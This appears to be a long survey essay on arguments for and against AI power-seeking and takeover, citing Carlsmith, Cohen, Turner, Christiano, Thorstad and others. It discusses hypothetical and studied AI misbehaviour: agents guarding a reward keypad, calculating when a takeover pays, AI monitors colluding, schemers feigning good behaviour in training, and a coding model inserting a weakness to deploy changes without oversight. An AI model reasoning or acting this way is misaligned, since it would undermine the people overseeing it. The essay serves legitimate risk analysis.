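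Some critics would abandon such counts altogether. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) argues that it is invalid to assign equal probabilities to an AI's possible goals merely because we cannot tell them apart. Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length on power-seeking AI, defends a looser use of counting. In his example, someone guessing where Bob went for dinner, without knowing his tastes, can reasonably give some weight to the number of restaurants of each kind. Carlsmith asks what the critics would do instead. The essay on Bertrand's paradox also accepts that counts are some evidence, but weaker evidence the less they reflect how developers train AI systems.

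Symmetry describes the beliefs of someone who has no information about the agent. But people who study a trained system know roughly what data it learned from and what behaviour its developers rewarded, and they can watch what it does. Suppose that C in the first tree is shutting down on request and that, given the evidence about training, C has a nine in ten chance of being the system's favourite outcome. The probability of going left then falls from two-thirds to one in ten. As one commenter on Gallow's draft said, the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one that the actual training procedure produces.

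Tarsney uses random goals to describe a default tendency, without claiming that the goals of real AI systems will be random or nearly random. He considers this tendency dangerous only if developers cannot be very confident, before they release a system, that training has removed it, and he is unsure whether that is true. Thorstad similarly takes Gallow's results to show that predictions of dangerous power-seeking need substantial assumptions about the agents, including how they learn and in what environment.

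## When does seeking power mean disempowering humans?

People who expect AI to disempower humanity make substantial assumptions about it, most importantly about how capable it will be. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. It argues that AI will not stop at human ability, that a superintelligent system is very likely to pursue goals, that those goals are very likely to be wrong, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

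MIRI supports the claim about ability with comparisons between machines and brains. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, went from having no skill at the game to surpassing every human player in three days. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limits the size of human brains.

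How much a machine needs people depends on how far its abilities exceed theirs. A system slightly more capable than humans would still depend on them to run power stations and make chips, so it would have to bargain with them even if it cared nothing for them. A system far more capable could replace those workers. People would then have little to offer it, but they could still threaten it and would use land and energy that it wanted.

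The comparison with Go is better evidence that machines can far surpass people than that they would displace people quickly. A program can play millions of games against itself in a few days, but no machine can rehearse a takeover of the real world in the same way, and factories take time to build.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the argument into six premises about the world by 2070. He gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true.

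| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build powerful, planning AI systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
| This grows into the disempowerment of all humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
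| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published the estimate of about 5 per cent in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. Someone who now considers it settled that developers can build such systems, and have strong reasons to, gets about 10 per cent by multiplying the other four figures.

These numbers are personal judgements, and the total is sensitive to them. Raising both 40s to 60s would make it about 12 per cent. The numbers are more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling who is right. The 40 per cent in the fifth row bears most directly on disempowerment. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that people would contain AI systems even if those systems were already seeking power over people with serious effects.

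### An agent that wants its reward

Neither of these arguments depends on any particular goal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, instead consider an agent that has to work out its goal from the rewards people send it. They argue that the agent can never tell whether its goal is the reward itself or what the reward is meant to indicate. If people send a large reward because they are satisfied with something, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

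For example, suppose a supervisor uses a keypad each evening to score a warehouse robot out of ten for how tidy the shelves are. The scores so far fit two hypotheses, that points come from tidy shelves and that they come from whatever is entered on the keypad. The robot can test these by entering a ten itself on a day when the shelves are a mess. It receives ten points, and from then on its best plan for getting points is to control the keypad.

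The robot now has a reason to keep people away from the keypad. If there is a 1 per cent chance each day that somebody takes the keypad back for good, the robot can expect about 100 more days at ten points each, or 1,000 points. Halving that risk doubles the expected total, and so does halving it again. The daily score can never exceed ten, but a robot that cares equally about all future days always gains by reducing the risk further. In an article for The Decoder, the same researchers conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

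A robot that cared only about today's points would have no reason to guard the keypad for tomorrow. Cohen and his co-authors discuss this remedy and several others, and have concerns about all of them. An earlier paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), describes a design meant to remove the incentive. The agent learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor. Under a formal assumption, they prove that it eventually comes to believe, correctly, that nothing it does to the outside world affects its reward. So the danger depends on how people deliver the reward as well as on the agent's ability. It also depends on the agent caring about the reward itself, which training with rewards does not guarantee.

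### How wrong would the goals have to be?

The warehouse robot gives no weight to people's control over their future. Thorstad objects that a misaligned agent need not be like that. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but this would be no reason to expect a takeover.

Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough to lead an agent to disempower humanity. Under *catastrophic underweighting*, the agent sees much less wrong with disempowering people than it should. Under *rapid swamping*, it values something else so highly that an achievable amount of that thing outweighs the loss of human control. He accepts that flawed rewards and misgeneralised goals will produce some misalignment, and that some of it will escape detection. But the known cases are small, and many of them come from very simple systems. In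 one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad wants an argument that errors of this kind will grow until an agent would consider its goals worth the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, similarly argues that predictions of destruction need a much stronger claim than Bostrom's, namely that for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power is the AI's best chance of getting what it wants overall, even if this destroys humanity. A conflict of interests does not establish this claim. Nation-states plan for the long term, favour some people over others and come into conflict, but anyone predicting that they will destroy humanity would have to explain how, for instance by discussing nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them.

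Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that even an AI with alien motivations can be safe if it follows instructions in the situations that matter.

A defender of the argument can answer that strong optimisation turns small errors into large ones. In the green tea example, suppose the agent correctly values the loss of human control at minus a million units, but overvalues each cup that people drink by a thousandth of a unit. An error that small makes no difference to a system that runs a café. But a takeover would look worthwhile to the agent if it led people to drink more than a billion extra cups, and a machine in charge of the world's farmland could produce that much tea. This rapid swamping needs only a tiny error per cup, but it also needs the billionth cup to count for as much as the first. If the total overvaluation could never exceed a hundred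 units, the error would stay harmless however much tea people drank.

The results about proxies support this answer best when an objective omits human control altogether. The omission gives human control a weight of zero, the most extreme underweighting, and the theorems then predict that control falls to its lower bound if reducing it frees anything useful. Forgetting one line of an objective can therefore be a severe mistake in Thorstad's sense, even though it may look small to the designers.

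The support is much weaker for other errors. Cross and colleagues' theorem about a single wrong value does not show that training is likely to produce such an error. In Neth's world of happiness and beauty, a proxy that gave beauty a tenth of its proper weight still preserved some beauty. Preserving some human control would be less reassuring, because partial control may be worth little if the machine can overrule people whenever it matters. Still, Thorstad is right that the step from "slightly wrong" to "willing to disempower humanity" needs an argument, and the theorems provide one only for certain kinds of error.

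### When is a takeover worth attempting?

Tarsney's test for seeking absolute power applies to takeovers too. If a successful takeover is worth 1, a failed one 0 and cooperating with people v, an agent whose attempt would succeed with probability p prefers it only if

p > v

This helps to explain why some goals are much more dangerous than others. If a paperclip maximiser could make a trillion times as many paperclips by taking over, then v is one in a trillion, and even a nearly hopeless attempt is worth making. An agent that wants only a good score on this week's tasks might get 99 per cent of what it wants by cooperating, so it would need a better than 99 per cent chance of success for a takeover attempt to be worthwhile.

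In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith adds two considerations. An agent may dislike what it would have to do on the way to power, such as lying or hurting people, which he calls inhibition. It may also dislike ending up as a failed rebel, which he calls failure aversion. If the route to power costs c, and failure is worth −f instead of 0, the condition becomes

p > (v + f) / (1 − c + f)

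| Agent | v | c | f | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets half of what it wants by cooperating | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Also dislikes failure | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Dislikes the route instead | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 71% |
| Dislikes both | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 83% |
| Strongly dislikes the route | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | No chance is high enough |

The agent in the last row resembles Thorstad, who would not rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it.

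People can raise v by offering the agent a share of the resources. Suppose a takeover would have a 60 per cent chance of success. If the agent's value rises in proportion to its resources, it will refuse any peaceful arrangement that gives it less than 60 per cent of them. If its value rises with the square root of its resources, 36 per cent is enough, because the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. People might well prefer keeping 64 per cent for certain to a 40 per cent chance of keeping everything. But the arrangement may not last, because if this agent's chance of success later rises to 90 per cent, the share it needs rises to 81 per cent.

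Goals that are easy to satisfy carry their own risk. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers systems that pursue things like reward or continued deployment. Such systems often take so little to satisfy that other misaligned AIs, or people who want power, could easily recruit them. A system that would never start a takeover might therefore help with one in exchange for very little.

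Monitoring can reduce the chance that an AI's plan to gain power succeeds. Suppose a plan would succeed 80 per cent of the time if nobody were watching. If three monitors each have an independent 50 per cent chance of catching it, its chance of success falls to 10 per cent. If the monitors are AI systems and they all help the plan instead, the chance returns to 80 per cent. Carlsmith considers copies of one model highly likely to be aligned or misaligned together, and thinks some of this correlation may persist between models from different companies that use similar training methods. He expects that people will need very capable AI systems to restrain other very capable AI systems, which could leave people exposed to several systems acting together. Systems without long-term goals could do some of the checking, since tasks such as looking for a backdoor in code don't require such goals.

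Carlsmith calls power-seeking "easy" if an attempt would be highly likely to succeed, and "non-easy" if it would have a real but lower chance. Much of the classic literature describes a single superintelligence that could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Such an agent can ignore how bad failure would be, and can probably find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. The condition is then met if the agent would be at all better off in control than cooperating, and even a weak form of instrumental convergence suggests that it would be. When power-seeking is non-easy, every term in the formula matters, so showing that power would be useful is not enough to show that the agent would seek it.

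Even an easy takeover may not be worth it. In the discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier post by Carlsmith, a commenter observes that he does not fully share the values of almost anyone else on Earth, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him. But the rest of the world would gain very little by doing so, and most people have scruples about it. An AI system that stood to gain a planet's resources would have a much lower v, and whether it would have such scruples is disputed.

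People also disagree about how close AI systems are to being able to gain power easily. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, takes recent break-ins by AI agents seriously but doubts that they are precursors to a rogue AI overthrowing governments by military force. He quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who investigated the Hugging Face incident, on how such a takeover might happen. As an AI company hands more of its work to agents, rogue agents could come to control the company and the development of its next systems, at a time when governments and armies may fully depend on those systems. On this account, a takeover becomes easy partly because of what people have already handed over to AI.

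### Attempts that cannot succeed

The calculation assumes that the agent judges its chances well. Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that AI systems may become able to do serious damage before they can judge whether a plan makes sense. They are very good at self-contained tasks whose results a computer can check, such as hacking, but worse at telling whether a particular action helps a broader plan. Taylor adds that models may seek power without expecting it to be useful for anything else. Reinforcement learning could instil this tendency, as could training that leads a model to adopt a particular persona.

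Such a model could carry out dangerous steps in a plan that has no plausible chance of success. If v is 0.5 and the model puts its chance of success at 70 per cent, it will go ahead even if the true chance is one in a million. If one of the steps is disabling a hospital's computers, that will harm the hospital even though the plan later fails.

Taylor expects this danger to arrive before rational power-seeking. A failed attempt would not disempower humanity, and it might alert people to the problem while they could still correct it. But the calculation is less reassuring than it seemed, because a poor chance of success deters only an agent that recognises it. Taylor therefore recommends more effort to limit what AI systems can do, which works whether or not they judge their chances correctly.

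### Losing control without a takeover

*Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) covers only disempowerment through a recognisable and probably violent event, and leaves out gradual disempowerment. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano described a gradual route in which no system has to seize power.

He begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Persuading people is easier to measure than helping them find out what is true, and a fall in reported crime is easier to measure than a fall in crime. Trial and error works well on measurable goals because each attempt shows whether the number has improved. Machine learning can try far more strategies than people can, so it widens the gap between what society can measure and what it wants.

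For example, suppose a police force uses an AI system to reduce complaints about crime, and the number falls from 1,000 a month to 400. Perhaps 100 of the missing complaints are due to the police preventing crimes, and the other 500 are due to reporting being so tiresome that victims give up. Complaints have then fallen by 60 per cent, although crime has fallen by only 10 per cent.

Christiano expects people to notice such problems for a while and improve the measures. But as more of the economy and government runs on these systems, the repairs become too complicated for human reasoning. People then hand the repairs to AI systems too, and judge the results by some other measure. Investors still own profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is having the effect they wanted. Legislation gets better at appearing to solve problems. A state that slows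 its adoption of AI falls behind economically and militarily. Large attempts at reform eventually meet resistance from millions of systems, each pursuing a simple goal, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

Safeguards that make a takeover unattractive do not help here, because no system in this story compares p with v. The story also depends much less on the instrumental convergence thesis, since it requires only that a well-informed public would lower each system's score, not that any system seeks power in general. To stop the harm, people would have to switch off thousands of systems that they rely on for ordinary services, rather than a single recommender.

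The claim most open to doubt is that people will become unable to repair the measures. Institutions have long used bad proxies, and journalists, auditors and voters have often exposed them. AI could help with that, for instance by making it easier to survey a large sample of residents about whether they have been victims of crime. Christiano's prediction requires AI to improve the pursuit of measurable goals faster than it improves people's understanding of what is happening. Greenblatt's experience with coding models is slight evidence for this, since AI reviewers often accepted the models' flattering reports.

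Christiano also describes a more sudden ending, in which influence-seeking systems behave well until a war or cyberattack leaves people unable to recover from a wave of automation failures. But he thinks a similar result could happen without a visible catastrophe. As armies and bureaucracies become more automated, their leaders could keep formal authority but lose actual control, and find this out only when an order has no effect. Any emergency response would then have to go through the same automated systems.

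## Do trained AI systems maximise an objective?

Step 2 of the argument is that an AI system optimises its objective strongly. The test for when a takeover is worth attempting makes the stronger assumption that the agent compares its plans and takes the best one. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, not by programming it to choose this way. The result could be a maximiser, a set of habits or something in between.

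### Sure losses

Omohundro describes an agent with circular preferences that loses money on every round of trades. According to the coherence argument, every other agent that fails to maximise expected utility will also face some series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Developers and competitors have reason to remove such waste, so if the argument is right, advanced systems should end up as maximisers almost regardless of how they are trained.

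Supporters often cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent's choices can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two options, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change which it prefers.
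- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will risk C for a high enough chance of A, but not for a very low one.

Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that losses do not appear in this theorem or in most of the others that people cite. The theorems that do involve losses either concern only an agent's beliefs or assume completeness from the start. People have argued separately that breaking any one of the conditions leads to a sure loss, but those arguments rest on assumptions that a critic can reject.

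Thornley rejects an assumption behind the argument for completeness. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still can't choose, they have what he calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out. Such a person might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and lose a dollar. But they can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, they would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. If they know which trades are coming and can foresee their own choices, this rule never makes them act against a preference.

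A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that, by the same reasoning, there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because their assumptions do not always hold. Thornley replied that he was using earlier writers' definition of "coherence theorem". This part of the dispute is about what the term means, but a follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the underlying claim more precisely and proves that it is false in general.

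In a 2025 article, the philosopher Adam Bales adds that nobody has found a sure-loss argument for continuity. The closest case is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of it. This is odd, but it isn't a sure loss, because even the second penny removes a small risk.

Bales also doubts that competition removes every exploitable preference. Company boards vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences even when no member has them, yet companies survive. An exploitable preference does no harm until somebody exploits it, and fraudsters usually find it easier to lie to their victims than to lead them through a circle of trades. Removing every such preference would also take computing effort that a developer could put to better use.

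His last and most fundamental objection is that any behaviour maximises *some* utility function if the function can refer to times and actions. Someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to get the apple back seems to have wasted three pennies, but they may have wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. Predicting an agent's behaviour therefore requires knowing what sort of thing it values, which the coherence argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

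Bales accepts that pressure for competence may give systems a tendency to maximise expected utility, mostly in situations they often meet or where others would exploit them. Tarsney, whose theorems about power assume a maximiser, calls this a substantive assumption in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and is sceptical of the coherence argument for it. But an agent can want power without being a perfect maximiser. For example, an agent that cannot rank paperclips against cakes may still prefer more of both, and so want electricity, which helps to make either.

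### What reward does to a network

In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a warehouse robot learns that its points come from a keypad and ends up guarding the keypad. Turner describes a similar robot in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), but expects it to leave the reward button alone.

In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update that makes the robot's recent decisions more likely in similar situations, such as reaching for rubbish when it sees some. Turner describes this by saying that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The update works whether or not the robot knows the button exists. Later the robot discovers what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would only strengthen a habit of pressing buttons, and none of its existing habits gives it a reason to want that.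 If it has come to care about clearing up rubbish, it has a reason *not* to press the button, because a robot that cares about buttons clears up less.

Cohen and colleagues assume an agent that already plans to get as much reward as it can and only has to find out where reward comes from. Turner denies that training with rewards normally produces such an agent. He answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for whatever goes with high reward. For example, if an agent is rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit is the only red object there, training favours seeking red things as much as seeking reward.

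Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust a network's behaviour directly from reward. He grants that a robot which happened to press the button early in training might learn to keep pressing it, so he would keep the button out of its reach. He has since withdrawn another of his reasons, that a system would learn about reward too late for reward to become its main goal. Language models have read about reward before this kind of training begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. This is consistent with the versions of o3 whose honesty came to depend on what they had learned the grader rewards, though choosing what a grader rewards falls far short of seizing the keypad.

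Even if Turner is right, the robot may not be safe. His essay quotes Quintin Pope, a fellow researcher, as saying that an AI would probably want control of the button to stop people from changing its values. The robot would then guard the button to protect its goal of clearing up rubbish, and people would be locked out just as they were in the warehouse.

### Habits or aims?

A network made of habits need not have an overall aim. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) explains why training might still produce one. In this model, a pattern of thought gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Three different kinds of system could do equally well in training: one that seeks reward or something close to it, one that seeks something else in the long term and behaves well to gain influence, and one with a mix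 of motives, each of which works in its own setting.

Varied training makes a patchwork of narrow habits less likely. If a coding model trains on a thousand kinds of task, a trick for one kind gets stronger only on that kind, while a general habit of working out what the grader checks and providing it can get stronger on all of them. The general habit also works on new tasks, where the model has no tricks yet. But developers might use only two kinds of grader, say a set of tests and a reward model, in which case two motives would be enough. Mallen and Shlegeris add that narrow habits are faster to run, and that models may never try some behaviour that would have scored well. A comment on *Physics of RL*, a toy model of the same process, points out that general motives have this advantage only if what training strengthens in one setting carries over to others.

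Training on long tasks also encourages systems to pursue outcomes. A fixed routine works until something unexpected happens, which is almost certain over several hundred steps. If the grader checks only the final result, training favours whatever gets the system back on course. A system that notices the result is still missing and tries another way can fairly be described as pursuing an outcome. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) observes that long-horizon work rewards stable responses to setbacks, and that developers increasingly train models for consistency directly. This is a better reason than the coherence argument to expect goal-directed systems, because it is based on what developers actually do. It gives no reason to expect a single goal that stays the same from one task to the next.

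### How many goals fit the training?

If training does produce a goal, it seems likely to be a wrong one, because many goals would lead to good behaviour in training and developers intended only a few of them. Carlsmith has made a cautious version of this argument about schemers, systems that behave well in training to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to scheme, so more goals seem to produce schemers than well-behaved systems.

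In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that the same reasoning would predict that networks cannot learn addition from examples. They discuss a network that learned to add after training on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of numbers with up to four digits. It did so even though a rule that fits those 992 pairs could give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other pairs.

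Networks can represent useless rules, so an inability to do so does not explain this either. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment that rewarded networks for failing on new examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance elsewhere, and many of them were close to the good networks that ordinary training finds.

Carlsmith replied that expecting networks to memorise was reasonable before anyone had tried. He returned to Bob, whose choice of restaurant he had used to defend rough counting. Suppose a town has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and Bob turns out to have played golf. The count was a poor guide to his leisure, but that is little evidence of where he eats. To apply the lesson from addition to scheming, critics would have to name something that training favours and that well-behaved systems have but schemers lack. Carlsmith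 does not see what it would be, since a schemer also applies one general rule in training and afterwards. He added that the counts would hardly matter if critics had direct evidence of what training favours.

Belrose and Pope briefly suggest some evidence. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes gradually, whereas a scheming AI must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that nobody can stop it. This is the right kind of evidence, but a person's behaviour can change sharply without any change in what they want, for example when the police leave.

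The addition example does refute an argument that rests on counting alone, but it is less useful for predicting which general rule a network will learn when several fit the training data. The CoinRun agent, for instance, learned a general rule other than the intended one.

Belrose and Pope also argue that a network is unlikely to have a separate part that holds its goal, and that even a system with an explicit internal objective may not pursue it in any broad sense. They imagine a hospital planner that prompts a language model for many operation plans and picks the one that a second network rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would pick one whose risk the second network underestimates, such as cleaning the operating room for ever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the administrators. This is a good reason to doubt that strong selection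 always leads to seeking power, which weakens step 5. But the example also supports step 3, because a hospital that never operates is a clear case of proxy failure.

### The "hot mess" study

If a model has a wrong goal and pursues it competently, it should fail in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting their errors into two parts:

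error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. The main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has an average squared error of 4, all of it from bias, so it scores 0. A model that answers 8 and 12 equally often has the same average squared error, but its answers average 10, so none of the error comes from bias and it scores 1. A model that alternates between 11 and 13 scores 0.2. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of this split designed for probabilities.

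They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, general-knowledge and AI safety questions, and on repairing real software. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

| Comparison | What happened to error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Tasks with longer reasoning or more actions | Rose in every setting where they measured it |
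| Longer and shorter attempts at the same task | Higher for the longer ones, with similar accuracy |
| A larger reasoning budget | Fell slightly for most models |
| Averaging several answers | Fell |
| Larger Qwen3 models, easy questions | Fell |
| Larger Qwen3 models, hardest questions | Stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise |
| Larger imitation networks | Rose |

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

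*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the measure has little bearing on danger. A model that hardly ever errs scores nearly 1 for incoherence if its few errors are random, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as highly coherent. It also notes that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. A member of the research team agreed in the comments that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply. In its revised summary, the team describes the link with intelligence as inconsistent and the effect of length as its most robust finding.

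That finding has a rival explanation too. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short chain of plausible reasoning may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one can support several. If so, longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model.

Inconsistent results can also come from a consistent aim. A weak chess player tries to win every game but loses each one in a different way. The study measures how reliably models reach the right result, which affects how dangerous they are, but it can't show that a model that fails in many ways has no consistent aim.

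Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a further limit of their study. They believe its tasks had no meaningful misspecification, because the right answer was what the developers wanted. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. Greater capability may reduce the first kind of bias, and variance as well, but it does not correct a wrong objective. They worry that the second kind of bias will come to dominate where objectives are badly specified. The study therefore gives some reason to doubt that models will pursue goals nobody trained them for, but it does not lessen the concern about bad proxies.

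### Agents on longer tasks

Most of these tasks were short compared with work that takes days. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) examines more than 3,100 attempts by agents at tasks of increasing length. As tasks got longer, agents failed more often and the mix of failures changed, with bad planning of sub-tasks and forgetting as the main ones. Early mistakes in a plan affected later actions, and agents lost track of constraints as their working memory filled up.

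Forgetting makes an agent worse at its job, but not always safer. An agent that forgets its task stops or starts doing something else. But if it remembers the task and forgets an instruction to leave the customer records alone, it pursues an objective that is missing a feature, as in the theorems about proxies.

Other evidence is mixed. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* cites work in which larger models have more consistent preferences and reasoning increases that consistency, although even capable models contradict themselves and their personas drift over long sessions. The finding about reasoning is compatible with the hot mess study, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still make scattered mistakes in reaching them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) discusses two possible ways to keep an agent to its objective: splitting the work into parts that are easier to align, and having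 the agent regularly check that it is still on course. The literature it reviews includes no benchmark that tests whether either method works over hours or days.

### What inconsistency takes away

Inconsistency most hinders a takeover that depends on a long secret plan. If the plan has 20 steps and a system has a 90 per cent chance of keeping to it at each one, the system will get through all 20 only about 12 per cent of the time. Copies of the system that work together would also have to keep to the same plan. Inconsistency therefore makes success in step 6 of the argument less likely and power-seeking in step 5 harder to predict.

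This protection weakens quickly as systems become more reliable, though. At 99 per cent reliability per step, the same plan succeeds 82 per cent of the time, and developers have a strong commercial reason to make that improvement because users also want long tasks finished. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed the theory in 2023, suggested that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By that rule, a system with ten times the capability of a rival is still twice as effective if it wastes 80 per cent of that capability and the rival wastes none.

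That reduction in risk does not apply to harm that needs only one bad decision. If a model takes a destructive shortcut once in a thousand runs, it will do so about a thousand times in a million runs. Christiano's gradual route to disempowerment also remains possible, because it requires many systems that each increase some measure most of the time, but does not require any of them to keep the same goal from one day to the next.

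## Would an AI system that understands people still do the wrong thing?

Many people who hear the paperclip story object that a machine clever enough to defeat humanity would also understand that nobody wanted the world turned into paperclips. If it can predict what generals and engineers will do, they argue, it can surely work out what a factory manager meant by "as many as possible". The traditional answer is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. But language models plainly understand everyday requests, and this has made the objection more persuasive.

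### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. One premise, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and consider what lies outside it. The other premise, the orthogonality thesis, requires only instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at reaching whatever goal one has. The conclusion does not follow if the premises use different senses, and Müller and Cannon hold that at least one premise is false if both use the same sense. They accept that instrumental AI could still do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

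They are right that a machine could hardly escape human control without thinking about matters far outside its task, including its own goal. But an agent can think about a goal without giving it up, and a paperclip maximiser would judge its goal only by how many paperclips would result from pursuing it. The argument can therefore use general intelligence in both premises without contradiction.

The criticism is stronger when applied to a system with several motives, and trained models may well have several. Reflection could lead such a system to drop a harmful goal that conflicts with its other motives, but the system might instead keep that goal and drop a scruple.

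### Common sense about instructions

Russell imagines people asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person several tumours, because that is the fastest way to test its millions of candidate drugs. Thorstad agrees that something like this could happen if designers had to hard-code the goal as a simple instruction, but he sees no reason to assume that a superintelligence would need its goals in such a primitive form.

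He draws on the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 for language agents, which use a language model to plan in ordinary words. Language models show a consistently good understanding of morality, so they are much less prone to exploit a flaw in how someone has phrased a goal.

Thorstad tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls far from the best. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it said no, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering. It also rejected the game-playing agent's strategy of hoarding keys and ignoring the chests, because only opened chests earned points.

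These answers are good evidence against the idea that a machine would take every order literally. Thorstad's instruction left out nearly everything that mattered, and the model filled it in. But training had optimised a different objective from the one in the instruction. Developers train chat models largely to give answers that people approve of, and people approve of a refusal to give everyone cancer. Watching what a model does in the middle of a long, difficult task would be more informative than asking it what it would do.

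### Knowing what people want and being moved by it

The usual reply to the common-sense objection is that a machine could understand what people want and still act against it. A salesman on commission may know that a customer has no use for an extended warranty and sell it anyway, using his understanding of the customer to make the sale. A machine's knowledge of what people want helps it predict how they will react, but what it does with those predictions depends on its goals.

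Anca Dragan, a Berkeley roboticist who went to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, describes in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024) how her own worry moved in this direction. About ten years ago, she worried that a robot told to clean up a room might really not know that people would want a beautifully built house of cards left standing.

Google's Gemini can now state this when asked. Dragan now worries that developers cannot extract such knowledge from a model and make it part of the optimisation target. Instead they infer the target from human feedback, which is often wrong. Suppose an AI assistant hacks a full restaurant's booking system and puts the user's name on somebody else's reservation. The user sees only that there is a table and gives the assistant a thumbs-up.

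Dragan's longer example is a coding model that people reward when its code changes are deployed. It learns to aim for deployment, whether or not the changes do what people want. While somebody checks every change, this differs little in practice from aiming to do what people want. Later, its users trust it to help with AI research and stop reading everything it writes. The best way to achieve its goal may then be to insert a weakness that lets it deploy changes without oversight. The model would know that nobody wanted the resulting flood of code changes, which Dragan compares to paperclips.

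Common sense prevents innocent misunderstandings of what people want, but the failures that remain are harder to correct. A model that sincerely believed people wanted endless code changes would have no reason to hide them, and people would have plenty of opportunities to correct it. A model that knows people would object can succeed on a large scale only by hiding what it is doing or stopping them from interfering. Dragan thinks the risk becomes large only if models can pursue goals coherently in situations unlike their training, an ability that the research on long tasks calls into question.

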